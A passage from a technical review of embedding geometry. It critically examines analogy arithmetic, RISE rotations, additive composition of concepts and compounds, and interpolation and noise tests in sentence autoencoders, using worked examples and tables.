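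Blain-Montesano and Langlais also measured how often the second sentence of a pair was already the nearest neighbour of the first. For most models, this was true of more than 80% of lexical and syntactic pairs, 30 to 50% of semantic pairs and almost no encyclopedic pairs. The exception was all-mpnet-base-v2, for which it was true of 46% of encyclopedic pairs. The unchanged-input baseline would score close to these figures if the inputs were excluded as answers, so an accuracy of 80% on lexical analogies would not be evidence that the arithmetic works.

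When the candidates included both the inputs and the distractors, accuracy was around 20% or higher for lexical and syntactic relations, depending on the model, and near zero for the other two groups. The researchers also trained two neural networks to predict $d$ from the three inputs, but neither beat simple arithmetic overall.

### Parallel offsets are not enough

Despite these failures, the offsets were more consistent than chance. Blain-Montesano and Langlais used the pairing consistency score, which tests whether the offsets of true pairs are more alike than those of pairs whose members have been shuffled. It needs no candidate set, and chance is 0.5. BERT scored 0.84 on lexical relations and 0.81 on syntactic ones, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 0.80 and 0.74. On semantic relations, both scored only slightly above 0.6.

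For many lexical and syntactic changes, the offsets share a direction, but adding one to $c$ rarely leads to $d$. The halfway condition explains why. An offset can point the right way and still be too short, or the second pair may also differ in details that the first pair's offset does not include. The summed word vectors scored 0.86 and 0.87 on the same two groups, so the shared direction may reflect only a shared change of vocabulary.

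The easiest relations may not require much understanding, either. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that anyone can complete "try" is to "trying" as "zoop" is to what, although "zoop" has no meaning. Encyclopedic relations have a different problem, because many of them map several items to one. If one offset $o$ took two explorers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, exactly to the same sentence about explorers, then

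$$c_1+o=c_2+o\quad\Rightarrow\quad c_1=c_2$$

and the two people would need identical embeddings. Such a relation can hold only approximately in a space that also keeps the people apart.

### A controlled test on newer models

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests 44,468 analogies between sentences of the form "the doctor will see the chef" in three recent embedding models and three language models. Each analogy changes only the subject or only the object. For example, the offset from "the doctor will help the pilot" to "the lawyer will help the pilot" should turn "the doctor will see the chef" into "the lawyer will see the chef".

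The candidates are all 29,645 sentences that the template allows, including the three inputs. This set is much better than random sentences because it contains every near miss, such as "The chef will see the lawyer", which has the same words as the right answer. The paper reports that the models' representations obey these analogies. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This result is expected if representations bind words to roles, because the subtraction then cancels everything except the changed binding.

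The arithmetic works here, but the test is narrow. Every sentence has the same length and structure, and every edit replaces one occupation with another in a fixed position. Replacing a noun is also a large change to a six-word sentence, which makes it easier for the offset to move $c$ past the halfway point. Changing tense or negation in varied sentences is harder, and the 2024 results give little reason to expect the arithmetic to work as well there.

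### Arithmetic in a subspace

Analogies may work poorly because the full vector contains too much irrelevant information. Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic, the second the tense and the third an incidental choice of words. Let $a=(0,0,0)$, $b=(0,1,0)$, $c=(3,0,0)$ and $d=(3,1,2)$. The prediction $b-a+c=(3,1,0)$ is at distance 1 from $c$ and 2 from the correct answer, $d$, so $c$ is chosen. Without the third coordinate, the prediction equals $d$.

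Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found an effect like this for single words in Llama-2-7b, a language model from 2023. They used two kinds of attention head that earlier work had identified. Concept heads copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and token heads copy its exact form. Each head applies two weight matrices, $V$ and $O$, to the information it copies. Summing their products over the 80 strongest heads of one kind gives a single transformation:

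$$L=\sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

The researchers applied $L$ to every word's vector before doing the arithmetic. With concept heads, accuracy rose from 47% to 80% on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". The candidate answers were all the words in each task, including the input words, which accounted for many of the remaining errors.

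$L$ keeps some information from every direction, so it is not strictly a projection. But accuracy held up when the researchers reduced it from 4,096 dimensions to 256. A sum over all the model's attention heads did worse on most tasks, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered.

That choice was also independent of the test, since the heads were selected for how they copy text, not for how well they solve analogies. The same separation matters for sentence embeddings, because a subspace fitted to the test analogies could raise the score without revealing any general structure.

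Some relations cannot be represented by a fixed offset in any subspace. Feucht and colleagues give the example of opposites. If "possible" minus "impossible" must equal "impossible" minus "possible", the offset equals its own negative and can only be zero. The same applies to a rule that negates affirmative sentences and removes the negation from negative ones. A fixed offset can represent at most one direction, such as from affirmative to negative.

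### What does the computed vector mean?

Even a strict analogy test ends by choosing an item from a list. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, object to this step. "Queen" can be the nearest permitted word to king minus man plus woman even if the computed vector represents "queen" poorly, as long as the other permitted words are further away. Word embeddings also provide no independent way to find out what an arbitrary point means.

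Their own experiments avoid the problem by doing arithmetic on the parameters of small neural networks. Each network generates sequences of a certain kind, such as "5 42 5 42". The researchers add and subtract the parameters of three networks to get a fourth, which they can test by running it. In the simplest setting, with transformers trained to learn new sequences quickly, the computed networks generated the intended sequences almost without error. The experiments are an example of a direct test, although they use parameters rather than embeddings.

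The nearest equivalent for activations is to turn the computed vector into text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did this for word analogies in four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. The researchers computed $b-a+c$ for 30,176 word analogies and sampled four descriptions of each result.

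At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word. They almost never named $a$, the word the arithmetic subtracts, but they named $c$ in 45 to 78% of cases. The computed vector therefore often kept some of the input along with the answer, which a single nearest neighbour would not reveal.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used a control with the same purpose as the unchanged-input baseline. They described the activation of $c$ alone and excluded every analogy in which this already produced the expected word. In the remaining analogies, the computed vector still produced that word in 77 to 82% of descriptions. However, the describer is a language model, so it might supply "Beijing" from its own knowledge when given a vector that contains "China" and "capital city" as separate ideas.

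For sentence embeddings, a decoder such as SONAR's could serve the same purpose. The researcher would decode $b-a+c$ and check whether the output is $d$ or a paraphrase of it, then decode $c$ alone as the baseline. This removes the need for a candidate list, but the result depends on the decoder, which may turn an imprecise vector into a fluent sentence.

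## Fitting one transformation to many sentence pairs

An analogy test takes its offset from a single pair, so the offset includes everything that differs between the two sentences, including incidental word choices. A stronger test uses hundreds of pairs that share one change of meaning, such as from affirmative to negative. The researcher fits a single operation to the training pairs and applies it to new sentences. Incidental differences tend to cancel across pairs, leaving the change they share.

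### Four operations to fit

Let $n_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th original sentence and $v_i$ that of its changed version, with $M$ training pairs. The simplest operation is a mean offset, which moves every new embedding $n$ by the same vector $d$:

$$\hat v=n+d,\qquad d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(v_i-n_i)$$

An affine map also lets the movement depend on the sentence:

$$\hat v=Wn+b$$

The matrix $W$ mixes the coordinates, and the mean offset is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix $I$. Suppose one coordinate is 1 in affirmative sentences and −1 in negative ones. Multiplying it by −1 changes 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, but no fixed offset can do both.

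This freedom makes overfitting easy. For embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, an affine map has 1,049,600 adjustable numbers. It can usually fit 1,000 training pairs exactly, even if someone has shuffled the targets. The fit therefore needs a penalty, such as

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\|Wn_i+b-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-I\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls $W$ towards the identity. With a large $\lambda$, the map becomes a mean offset.

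A single global rotation drops $b$ and allows only matrices $Q$ that preserve lengths and angles. The usual way to fit one is Procrustes alignment, which also permits reflections:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\|Qn_i-v_i\|^2$$

A single rotation makes two predictions exactly as similar to each other as the original sentences were. If negated sentences are more alike than affirmative ones, the rotation cannot reproduce that difference.

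Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Steering Embedding Models with Geometric Rotation*, propose a fourth operation, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE). Many embedding models output vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. Adding an offset generally leads off that surface, so RISE moves along it instead. It has three steps:

1. **Measure each change along the surface.** The angle between $n$ and $v$ is $\theta=\arccos(n\cdot v)$. The tangent vector at $n$ that points towards $v$ and has length $\theta$ is
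$$t=\theta\,\frac{v-(n\cdot v)\,n}{\|v-(n\cdot v)\,n\|}$$
2. **Align the starting points and average.** For each $n_i$, an orthogonal matrix $R(n_i)$ turns $n_i$ to a fixed reference direction $e_1$. Applying the same matrix to each pair's tangent vector $t_i$ makes these vectors comparable, and their average is the prototype:
$$p=\frac{R(n_1)\,t_1+\dots+R(n_M)\,t_M}{M}$$
3. **Apply the prototype to a new sentence.** The inverse matrix turns $p$ back to the new starting point, giving $\xi=R(n)^\top p$. The prediction follows the surface in that direction:
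$$\hat v=\cos(\|\xi\|)\,n+\sin(\|\xi\|)\,\frac{\xi}{\|\xi\|}$$

Suppose the only training pair is $n_1=(0,1,0)$ and $v_1=(0,0.8,0.6)$. The tangent vector is (0, 0, 0.64), a step of 0.64 radians towards the third axis. Aligning $n_1$ with the reference direction (1, 0, 0) swaps the first two coordinates and leaves this step unchanged. For a new sentence at (1, 0, 0), RISE predicts (0.8, 0, 0.6). Adding the ordinary offset, (0, −0.2, 0.6), to the new sentence gives (1, −0.2, 0.6). The −0.2 comes from the topic of the training sentence and is unrelated to the new one. Even so, the two predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

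### RISE in seven languages

Freenor and Alvarez tested three changes: negating a sentence, making it conditional and making it more polite. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 neutral sentences in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu) and three altered versions of each sentence. The researchers embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the multilingual embedding model bge-m3, and multilingual BERT.

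Freenor and Alvarez learned each prototype in one language and tested it in all seven. The score is the average cosine between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the actual altered sentence. Across all models and language pairs, negation scored 0.788, conditionality 0.780 and politeness 0.762. Individual scores for negation ranged from 0.686 to 0.918. Politeness varied the most, which they attribute to cultural differences in how people express it.

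Prototypes transferred well between languages. Freenor and Alvarez measured each prototype's advantage over random prototypes of the same length, and in a new language this advantage was 77 to 95% as large as in the original language. The lowest figure was for politeness in multilingual BERT.

They also mapped prototypes from text-embedding-3-large into bge-m3, using a separate method for aligning two embedding spaces. After this transfer, scores were 0.80 to 0.82 for English, 0.70 to 0.75 for most other languages and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

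Alignment also inflates the measured similarity between languages. For each language, the researchers averaged the aligned embeddings of the negated sentences, and the averages for any two languages had a cosine above 0.95. But alignment turns every original sentence to the same reference direction, so all the averages share a large component along it. Suppose each original has a cosine of 0.75 with its negation, and the average change has length 0.25 at right angles to the reference direction. Two languages with unrelated changes could then have the averages (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.25), whose cosine is 0.90. Comparing the prototypes themselves would avoid this problem.

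Freenor and Alvarez also prove that the order of two small RISE steps makes little difference. The proof uses only the geometry of a sphere and holds equally for two random prototypes. The result is therefore not evidence about how embeddings represent meaning, although Freenor and Alvarez present it as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

### How much of the gap does a prediction close?

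A score of 0.788 is hard to interpret without the unchanged-input baseline, which here is the average cosine between each original sentence and its altered version. Embedding models often place a sentence close to its negation, so this baseline could be high. Writing $s$ for the method's score and $b$ for the baseline, the gain is

$$g=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A perfect prediction has a gain of 1 and an unchanged input has a gain of 0. If sentences and their negations already have an average cosine of 0.75, the gain is

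$$g=\frac{0.788-0.75}{1-0.75}=0.15$$

so RISE closes only 15% of the remaining gap. In degrees, the error falls from 41.4 to 38.0. If the baseline were 0.80, a score of 0.788 would be worse than leaving the sentence alone.

The gain also measures how parallel the offsets are. Let $o_i=v_i-n_i$ be the offset of pair $i$ and $d$ the mean offset. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|o_i-d\|^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|o_i\|^2-\|d\|^2$$

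The left side is the average squared error after adding $d$, and the first term on the right is the average squared error of the unchanged input. Adding the mean offset removes a share of the error equal to $\|d\|^2$ divided by that first term. If the offsets have equal length and there are many pairs, this share is the average cosine between the offsets. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for such vectors the share is also roughly the gain $g$.

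A gain of 15% would therefore mean that the average cosine between offsets is only about 0.15, and that the mean offset moves a typical sentence about 15% of the way to its target. A typical sentence would then fail an analogy test that allows the input as an answer, because the prediction has to get more than halfway to the target.

Freenor and Alvarez do not report the unchanged-input baseline, so the actual gain is unknown. Random prototypes cannot replace it, because a step in a random direction usually leads further from the target than no step at all. Their scores are also on a different scale from cosine similarity. For negation in English with text-embedding-3-large, RISE scores 0.210 and the random prototypes average 0.041. If the original cosine were 0.75, a random step no longer than the average change would still leave an expected cosine of at least 0.56, far above the reported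 0.041. The paper calls its scores "normalized improvement" but does not define the term.

Another possible confound is that the prompts asked GPT-4.5 for terse, blunt originals and then for rewrites that sound natural or polite, so part of each prototype may represent a change of style or length. One could check this by applying the politeness prototype to the negation pairs. Only the amount by which the negation prototype outperforms the politeness prototype would be specific to negation.

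### Does the rotation help?

*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2026), a revised version of the study, compares RISE with a mean offset and a single rotation. It also uses two English datasets. BLiMP pairs grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones, and SICK pairs sentences that may entail or contradict each other.

| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Transfer between languages |
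|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean offset | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Single rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The mean offset scores nearly the same as RISE everywhere. Like RISE, it averages tangent vectors and moves along the sphere, but it omits the alignment step, so the comparison shows that alignment adds very little to these scores. The study has no ordinary, straight-line mean offset, so it does not support Freenor and Alvarez's conclusion that curved methods beat straight ones.

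The near-tie is unsurprising given how the alignment works. Both of the paper's constructions of $R(n)$ change only the plane that contains $n$ and the reference direction. If that direction is one of 1,024 coordinate axes and no coordinate dominates, a tangent vector's component along it is typically about 1/32 of the vector's length, so aligning the vector changes it by only about 4% of its length.

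Freenor and Alvarez say a single rotation fails across languages because it is too rigid, but too little data may also explain the failure. With 1,000 training sentences, the inputs span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions in text-embedding-3-large. The fit leaves the rotation arbitrary in the other dimensions, where sentences in a new language may partly lie. The same method has the best score on BLiMP, where the two sentences in a pair are almost identical. Leaving every vector unchanged is itself a rotation, so the high score may largely reflect a high baseline.

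The SICK scores are inconsistent between tables. A separate table of RISE results lists 0.623 for text-embedding-3-large, 0.631 for bge-m3 and 0.736 for multilingual BERT, but the comparison with the baselines gives 0.84, which is too high to be an average of the three. The BLiMP scores also differ, with 0.929 to 0.961 in one table and 0.97 in the other. The paper does not explain either discrepancy. The two tables may use different sentence pairs or data splits, so it is safer to compare methods only within one table.

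A test on negation provides better evidence than the cosines. Freenor and Alvarez trained a classifier on transformed embeddings to detect negation in 1,919 new English sentences, about half of them negated. Its accuracy was 93.0% with RISE and 87.2% with the mean offset. The classifier would have had nothing to learn from if the transformations had left the affirmative embeddings unchanged, so both must add something that real negated sentences share. That could simply be the presence of words like "not". The gap between the methods is larger than their similar cosines would suggest, but it comes from a single task.

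### Building embeddings from concepts

A mean offset represents only one change of meaning. The linear representation hypothesis treats the whole embedding as a sum of concept vectors, a property called additive composition. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,458 requests to digital assistants. Each request has three or four concept labels from a list of 47. For example, a request for an adventure movie at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre".

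The first method was canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the concept labels and a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. In both models tested this way, the correlations were well above those for randomly matched labels and embeddings. This shows a linear relation between concepts and embeddings, but not that one can predict the embedding of a new combination of concepts.

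For that second test, they grouped the requests by their combination of concepts, which gave 90 groups of about 27 requests on average, and averaged the embeddings in each group. They then looked for concept vectors that satisfy

$$AX=U$$

Each row of $A$ marks a group's concepts with ones and the other concepts with zeros. The matching row of $U$ is the group's average embedding, and each row of $X$ is the unknown vector for one concept. For each group, the researchers solved for $X$ by least squares using the other 89 groups, then added up the vectors for the left-out group's concepts to predict its average embedding.

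If the equation held exactly, analogies between groups would also work. But the fit uses all the groups at once, so it depends less on any single group than an analogy does.

As a control, Guo and colleagues shuffled the rows of $A$ 100 times, which gave each average embedding the concepts of a different group. They measured the cosine between predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the correct group was among the five nearest to the prediction. The gain in the last column uses the shuffled cosine as $b$:

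| Model | Cosine: real / shuffled | Correct group in top five: real / shuffled | Gain over shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.776 / 0.487 | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.56 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 / 0.494 | 0.57 / 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7b, averaged | 0.936 / 0.815 | 0.52 / 0.05 | 0.65 |

All differences between real and shuffled scores were significant (p < 0.01). Llama looks far more additive than the embedding models when judged by raw cosine, but its shuffled cosine is also very high, and it is the worst of the three at retrieving the correct group.

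The concept vectors therefore predict new combinations to some extent. But averaging the requests in each group removes much of what distinguishes one sentence from another, so this tests broad content. An average of fixed word vectors might also do well, because requests with the same concepts use similar words. The study does not include that comparison. The matrix $A$ records only which concepts occur, so the test cannot show whether the embeddings encode who did what to whom.

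A more demanding control than shuffling would predict each missing group from the group that shares the most concepts with it, because shuffling destroys this overlap as well as any additive structure. If two groups differ in only one concept, their averages may be close enough for the correct group to reach the top five without any addition.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to the [CLS] vectors of BERT models saved at different stages of training and concluded that additive structure emerges during training. Before training, the real and shuffled cosines were almost identical, at 0.9884 and 0.9882, but the correct group was already in the top five 44% of the time. That figure peaked at 55% during training and was 48% after two million steps. A network with random weights, which still receives different words for different concepts, therefore achieved much of the retrieval success.

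In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the cosine fell from 0.94 in the second-to-last layer to 0.78 in the last. The shuffled cosine fell more, from 0.83 to 0.49, which means that much of the drop comes from the embeddings being more spread out in the last layer. The gain over shuffled fell from 0.66 to 0.56, and retrieval fell only from 62% to 59%.

Even in the best of the three models, the correct group was still outside the top five 41% of the time. Guo and colleagues point out that some of these failures may come from the labels, since a cinema's name can reveal its location even when "location" is not among them. A poor prediction therefore doesn't prove that the embedding combines concepts nonlinearly.

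### Adding the parts of a compound

Compound words allow a simpler test, because the model can embed the parts and the whole separately. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of predicting the embeddings of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", from the embeddings of their two parts. The simplest adds the two vectors. Another, ridge regression, learns a penalised linear map from all the coordinates of both parts.

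They also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of these cosines differed from that for random pairs of compounds. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Model | Cosine: addition / ridge | Divergence from random pairs: addition / ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 / 0.922 | 0.824 / 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 / 0.914 | 0.829 / 0.831 |
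| OpenAI | 0.609 / 0.767 | 0.819 / 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 / 0.932 | 0.289 / 0.501 |

In the Google, Mistral and OpenAI models, addition works almost as well as ridge regression by the second measure, though not by cosine. In BERT it is clearly worse by the second measure. BERT has the highest cosines but the least separation from random pairs. A narrow cone of vectors would produce this pattern. If any three vectors of length 1 had pairwise cosines of $c$, the sum of two would have the following cosine with the third:

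$$\frac{2c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

For $c=0.86$ this is 0.89, about the same as BERT's score for addition, even though the three words might be unrelated.

Random pairs are an easy baseline to beat for the other models too. "Bookstore" should be closer to "book" than to "seashell" even in a model that does not combine meanings systematically. The cosine between the compound and its closer part would be a better baseline, because it would show what the other part contributes.

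Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, addition scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on the existing ones. The researchers suggest that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not their training data. The result shows that addition can work on compounds a model has never seen. But the model could have learned a general way to combine words from training on other words, so researchers would need to test untrained networks to separate the two explanations.

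Addition also ignores order, so it predicts the same vector for "houseboat" and "boathouse". Giving the first and second parts different weights could separate them, but this raised the average cosine by at most 0.002 in any of the four models.

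## Testing whether meaning changes continuously across the space

Analogies and fitted transformations test where a vector ends up after a single step. Semantic continuity, the gradual change of meaning across the space, concerns everything in between. Researchers who call a space "smooth" may have tested any of four properties:

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of small noise | Add random noise to a sentence's vector, decode it, and compare the text with what the clean vector gives |
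| Decodability of intermediate points | Take points between two sentence vectors and count how many decode into grammatical text |
| Gradual change of meaning along a path | Decode a series of points and measure how much the meaning changes at each step |
| Nearness of meaning for near points | Find real sentences whose vectors lie close together and have people rate how alike they are |

A space can tolerate noise and decode every point into a real sentence even if meaning doesn't change continuously across it. Suppose an encoder gives every sentence a random vector of length 1, and the decoder returns the sentence whose vector is nearest. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a little noise doesn't change the output, and every point decodes into a real sentence. But neighboring sentences are no more alike in meaning than any other two. Along a straight line between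 two sentences' vectors, the decoder returns the first sentence until halfway and then jumps to the second.

The fourth property needs no decoder, so it is the easiest to test on a dedicated embedding model. Random sentence pairs are unsuitable because they differ in topic, and a model can therefore pass just by separating topics. The sample should include minimal pairs, and the worst cases matter more than the average. SONAR gives a funding notice and its negation a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is a clear failure however well it does on other pairs.

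### Interpolating between two sentences

The other path-based tests use interpolation. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the vectors of two sentences, the points on the straight line between them are

$$z(t)=(1-t)\,z_1+t\,z_2$$

The researcher raises $t$ from 0 to 1, often in steps of 0.1, and reads each point as text.

Points on the straight line between two vectors of length 1 are shorter than the vectors. If the vectors have a cosine of $c$, the midpoint has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 if they are perpendicular. A decoder that has only received vectors of length 1 may handle such a point badly just because of its length. Rescaling every point to length 1 removes the problem.

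The midpoint's cosine with each end is also $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. If two sentences have a cosine of 0.75, their midpoint has a cosine of 0.94 with each. This holds for any two vectors, so it is not evidence that the midpoint has an intermediate meaning.

Researchers can turn a point in the space into a sentence in three ways. Some models, such as SONAR, come with a decoder. For a model without one, researchers can train an inversion model, a separate network that learns to recover sentences from the frozen encoder's vectors. The third option is to look up the point's nearest neighbour in a list of sentences. This needs no training, but with a sparse list, meaning appears to change in jumps in any space.

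### Why words change in jumps

Text consists of whole words, so decoded sentences would jump in places even if the space were perfectly continuous. Suppose a decoder such as SONAR's generates text from points along a path from "A man is running in the park" to "A man is walking in the library". No word lies halfway between "park" and "library", so at some point one has to replace the other. A test of continuity therefore has to measure how large the jumps are and whether they lead towards the second sentence.

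Let $s_0,\dots,s_K$ be the decoded sentences and $D$ a distance in meaning. Two numbers describe the path:

$$R=\frac{D(s_0,s_K)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}D(s_{k-1},s_k)},\qquad J=\frac{\max_k D(s_{k-1},s_k)}{D(s_0,s_K)}$$

$R$ measures how direct the path is, and equals 1 if it makes no detours. $J$ is the size of the largest jump relative to the whole distance. For a simple illustration, let $D$ count how many of two details, the activity and the place, differ between two sentences. Here are three imaginary paths:

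| Decoded sentences, in order | $R$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| running in the park, walking in the park, walking in the library | 1 | 0.5 |
| running in the park, walking in the library | 1 | 1 |
| running in the park, walking in the garden, reading in the library, walking in the library | 0.4 | 1 |

Only the first path changes the meaning gradually. The second has a perfect score for directness because it makes the whole change at once, so $R$ is misleading without $J$. In a real test, $D$ should come from human ratings or a separate model. Taking it from the embedding model under test would be circular, since the test is meant to check that model's distances.

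A decoder's word probabilities can show gradual changes that don't appear in its output. For example, the probability of "library" can rise slowly along the path while "park" is still the more likely word. Some of this smoothness is guaranteed, because a neural network computes a continuous function of its input. It is more informative to measure how steeply the probabilities change and whether unrelated words become likely in the middle of the path.

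### The decoder confound

A good decoder has learned what sentences look like, so the fluency of a decoded midpoint may come entirely from the decoder.

Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) address part of this problem in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a latent and then reconstructs the input from it. Theirs is a language model whose earlier layers encode and whose later layers decode. They trained a second model to generate latents for image captions. For 24 images, they decoded one latent five times with different random seeds, then decoded five different latents with the same seed. On a scale from 0 for identical captions to 1 for entirely different ones, the average difference was 0.016 when the seed changed and 0.829 when the latent changed.

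The decoder's random choices therefore contribute almost nothing to the content, but what it learned in training still might. A decoder that always turned a certain meaningless vector into the same plausible caption would score 0 in the first condition. The latents also came from a model trained to produce valid ones, whereas a midpoint may be unlike anything the decoder was trained on.

One further control is to decode random vectors of the same length as the points on the path. If these give equally fluent text, fluent text at the midpoints is little evidence that meaning changes continuously. Another is to encode the decoded sentence again and measure its distance from the point that produced it. In the imaginary space of random vectors, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors decodes into one of the two original sentences, which lies 0.71 away. A much shorter distance would mean that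 the encoder places the decoded sentence near the midpoint.

### Variational autoencoders

Bowman and colleagues (2016) popularized interpolation between sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They observed that points between two sentences in an ordinary autoencoder's space often decoded into ungrammatical text, and that a variational autoencoder produced much more fluent text.

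A variational autoencoder encodes a sentence $s$ as a small cloud of points, $q(z\mid s)$, instead of a single point. During training, the decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from a random point in the cloud. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid s)}\left[-\log p(s\mid z)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises clouds that differ from a standard normal distribution. This penalty draws all the clouds towards the same region and leaves fewer gaps between them.

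This explains why such spaces tolerate noise and have decodable midpoints, but neither term of the loss compares the meanings of sentences. Where two clouds overlap, the decoder can't determine which sentence to reconstruct, and its mistakes add less to the loss if the two sentences share most of their words. Minimising the loss therefore favours placing similarly worded sentences close together, even if they have opposite meanings, like "The door is open" and "The door is not open".

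### Regions for a word in a role

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2022), in *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder*, wanted the geometry to reflect thematic roles as well. They describe a sentence as a set of role-content pairs. "Animals require oxygen for survival" has "animals" as its agent, "require" as its verb, "oxygen" as the thing required and "for survival" as the purpose. In their theory, each pair corresponds to a convex cone, which is a region built from a set of vectors $v_i$ by adding them with weights that are never negative:

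$$C=\left\{\sum_i\alpha_i v_i:\ \alpha_i\geq 0\right\}$$

A sentence lies where the cones for all its pairs intersect.

Cones would explain why some vector operations work better than others. For example, the cone built from (2, 1) and (1, 2) contains their sum, (3, 3), and every point on the line segment between the two vectors, but not their difference, (1, −1). Adding or averaging the embeddings of two sentences with the same agent should therefore keep that agent, while subtracting one from the other can easily lose it.

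Convexity alone is not a strong finding. If a linear probe identifies sentences about animals by checking whether $w\cdot x>0$, the vectors that pass the check already form a convex cone. When such a probe detects any property in two sentences, it also detects that property at every point between their vectors, but the decoder's output at those points may still lack it.

These spaces were trained to have this structure. The 2022 model learned from sentences with role labels. For *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2024), the same researchers froze an autoencoder and trained another network to rearrange its space. This network is invertible, so every point in the new space corresponds to exactly one point in the old one, which the decoder can turn into a sentence. Training pulls each sentence towards the centre of the cluster for a role-content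 pair, such as "animals" as agent. Within a cluster, the target distribution has a variance of 0.4 in each direction, compared with 1 for a standard normal distribution.

To get more training sentences, Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of two sentences that shared a role-content pair, added random variation and decoded the result. They kept only sentences in which an automatic role labeller still found the pair, such as "an animal requires shelter", so the examples can't show how often averaging works.

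They compared their rearranged space with Optimus, an earlier variational autoencoder that combines BERT and GPT-2. Both paths lead from "animals require oxygen for survival" to "animals require food for survival":

| Point | Optimus | Rearranged space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | animals require oxygen to survival | animals require oxygen to survival |
| 2 | producer lives in an environment | animals require water |
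| 3 | human needs water and oxygen | animals require water and oxygen |
| 9 | animals eat food for survival | animals require food for survival |

The Optimus path passes through sentences about producers and humans, although both end sentences are about animals. The path through the rearranged space keeps the same agent and verb throughout. But "for survival" disappears at points 2 and 3 despite being in both end sentences, which should not happen if the space is organized into cones. "Oxygen" also disappears and then comes back. This is one published example, chosen as an illustration, from a collection of short science facts. It shows that training can make paths more orderly, but not that ordinary sentence embeddings have the same order.

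Another method, traversal, changes one coordinate of a vector at a time and decodes each new vector to show which parts of the sentence change. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) also describes a guided version that uses a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of thresholds to single coordinates. To move a sentence from the group containing "water" to the group containing "something", the method changes the coordinates so that the vector follows the branch of the tree that ends in the second group. If the decoded sentence changes as intended, the tree has identified coordinates that affect the decoder's output. But the vector moves directly across each threshold, so success does not show that the meaning changes gradually between the two groups.

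### Noise in a recent autoencoder

Newer autoencoders reconstruct text far more accurately, but their latents are larger than a sentence embedding. Pathak and colleagues' system represents each text by 256 vectors, each with 640 coordinates in the version built on Gemma, an open language model. The version built on Qwen, another open language model, reproduced up to 97.4% of documents word for word.

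Pathak and colleagues tested tolerance of noise by adding independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The Gemma version's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with the original text, was 0.995 without noise, 0.991 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.927 at $\sigma=0.5$. These high scores are limited evidence of robustness, because the largest of these noise levels is only about a tenth of the coordinates' overall standard deviation of 5.08. A few extreme values inflate that standard deviation, so it is hard to say how large the noise is relative to the typical spread.

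Scale can even reverse a comparison. These are two versions of the Qwen autoencoder, scored by how similar the words decoded from the noisy latent are to those decoded from the clean one:

| Training | Spread of the latent | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=1.5$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 2.21 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| With a penalty for smoothness and a refinement layer | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.853 | 0.263 |

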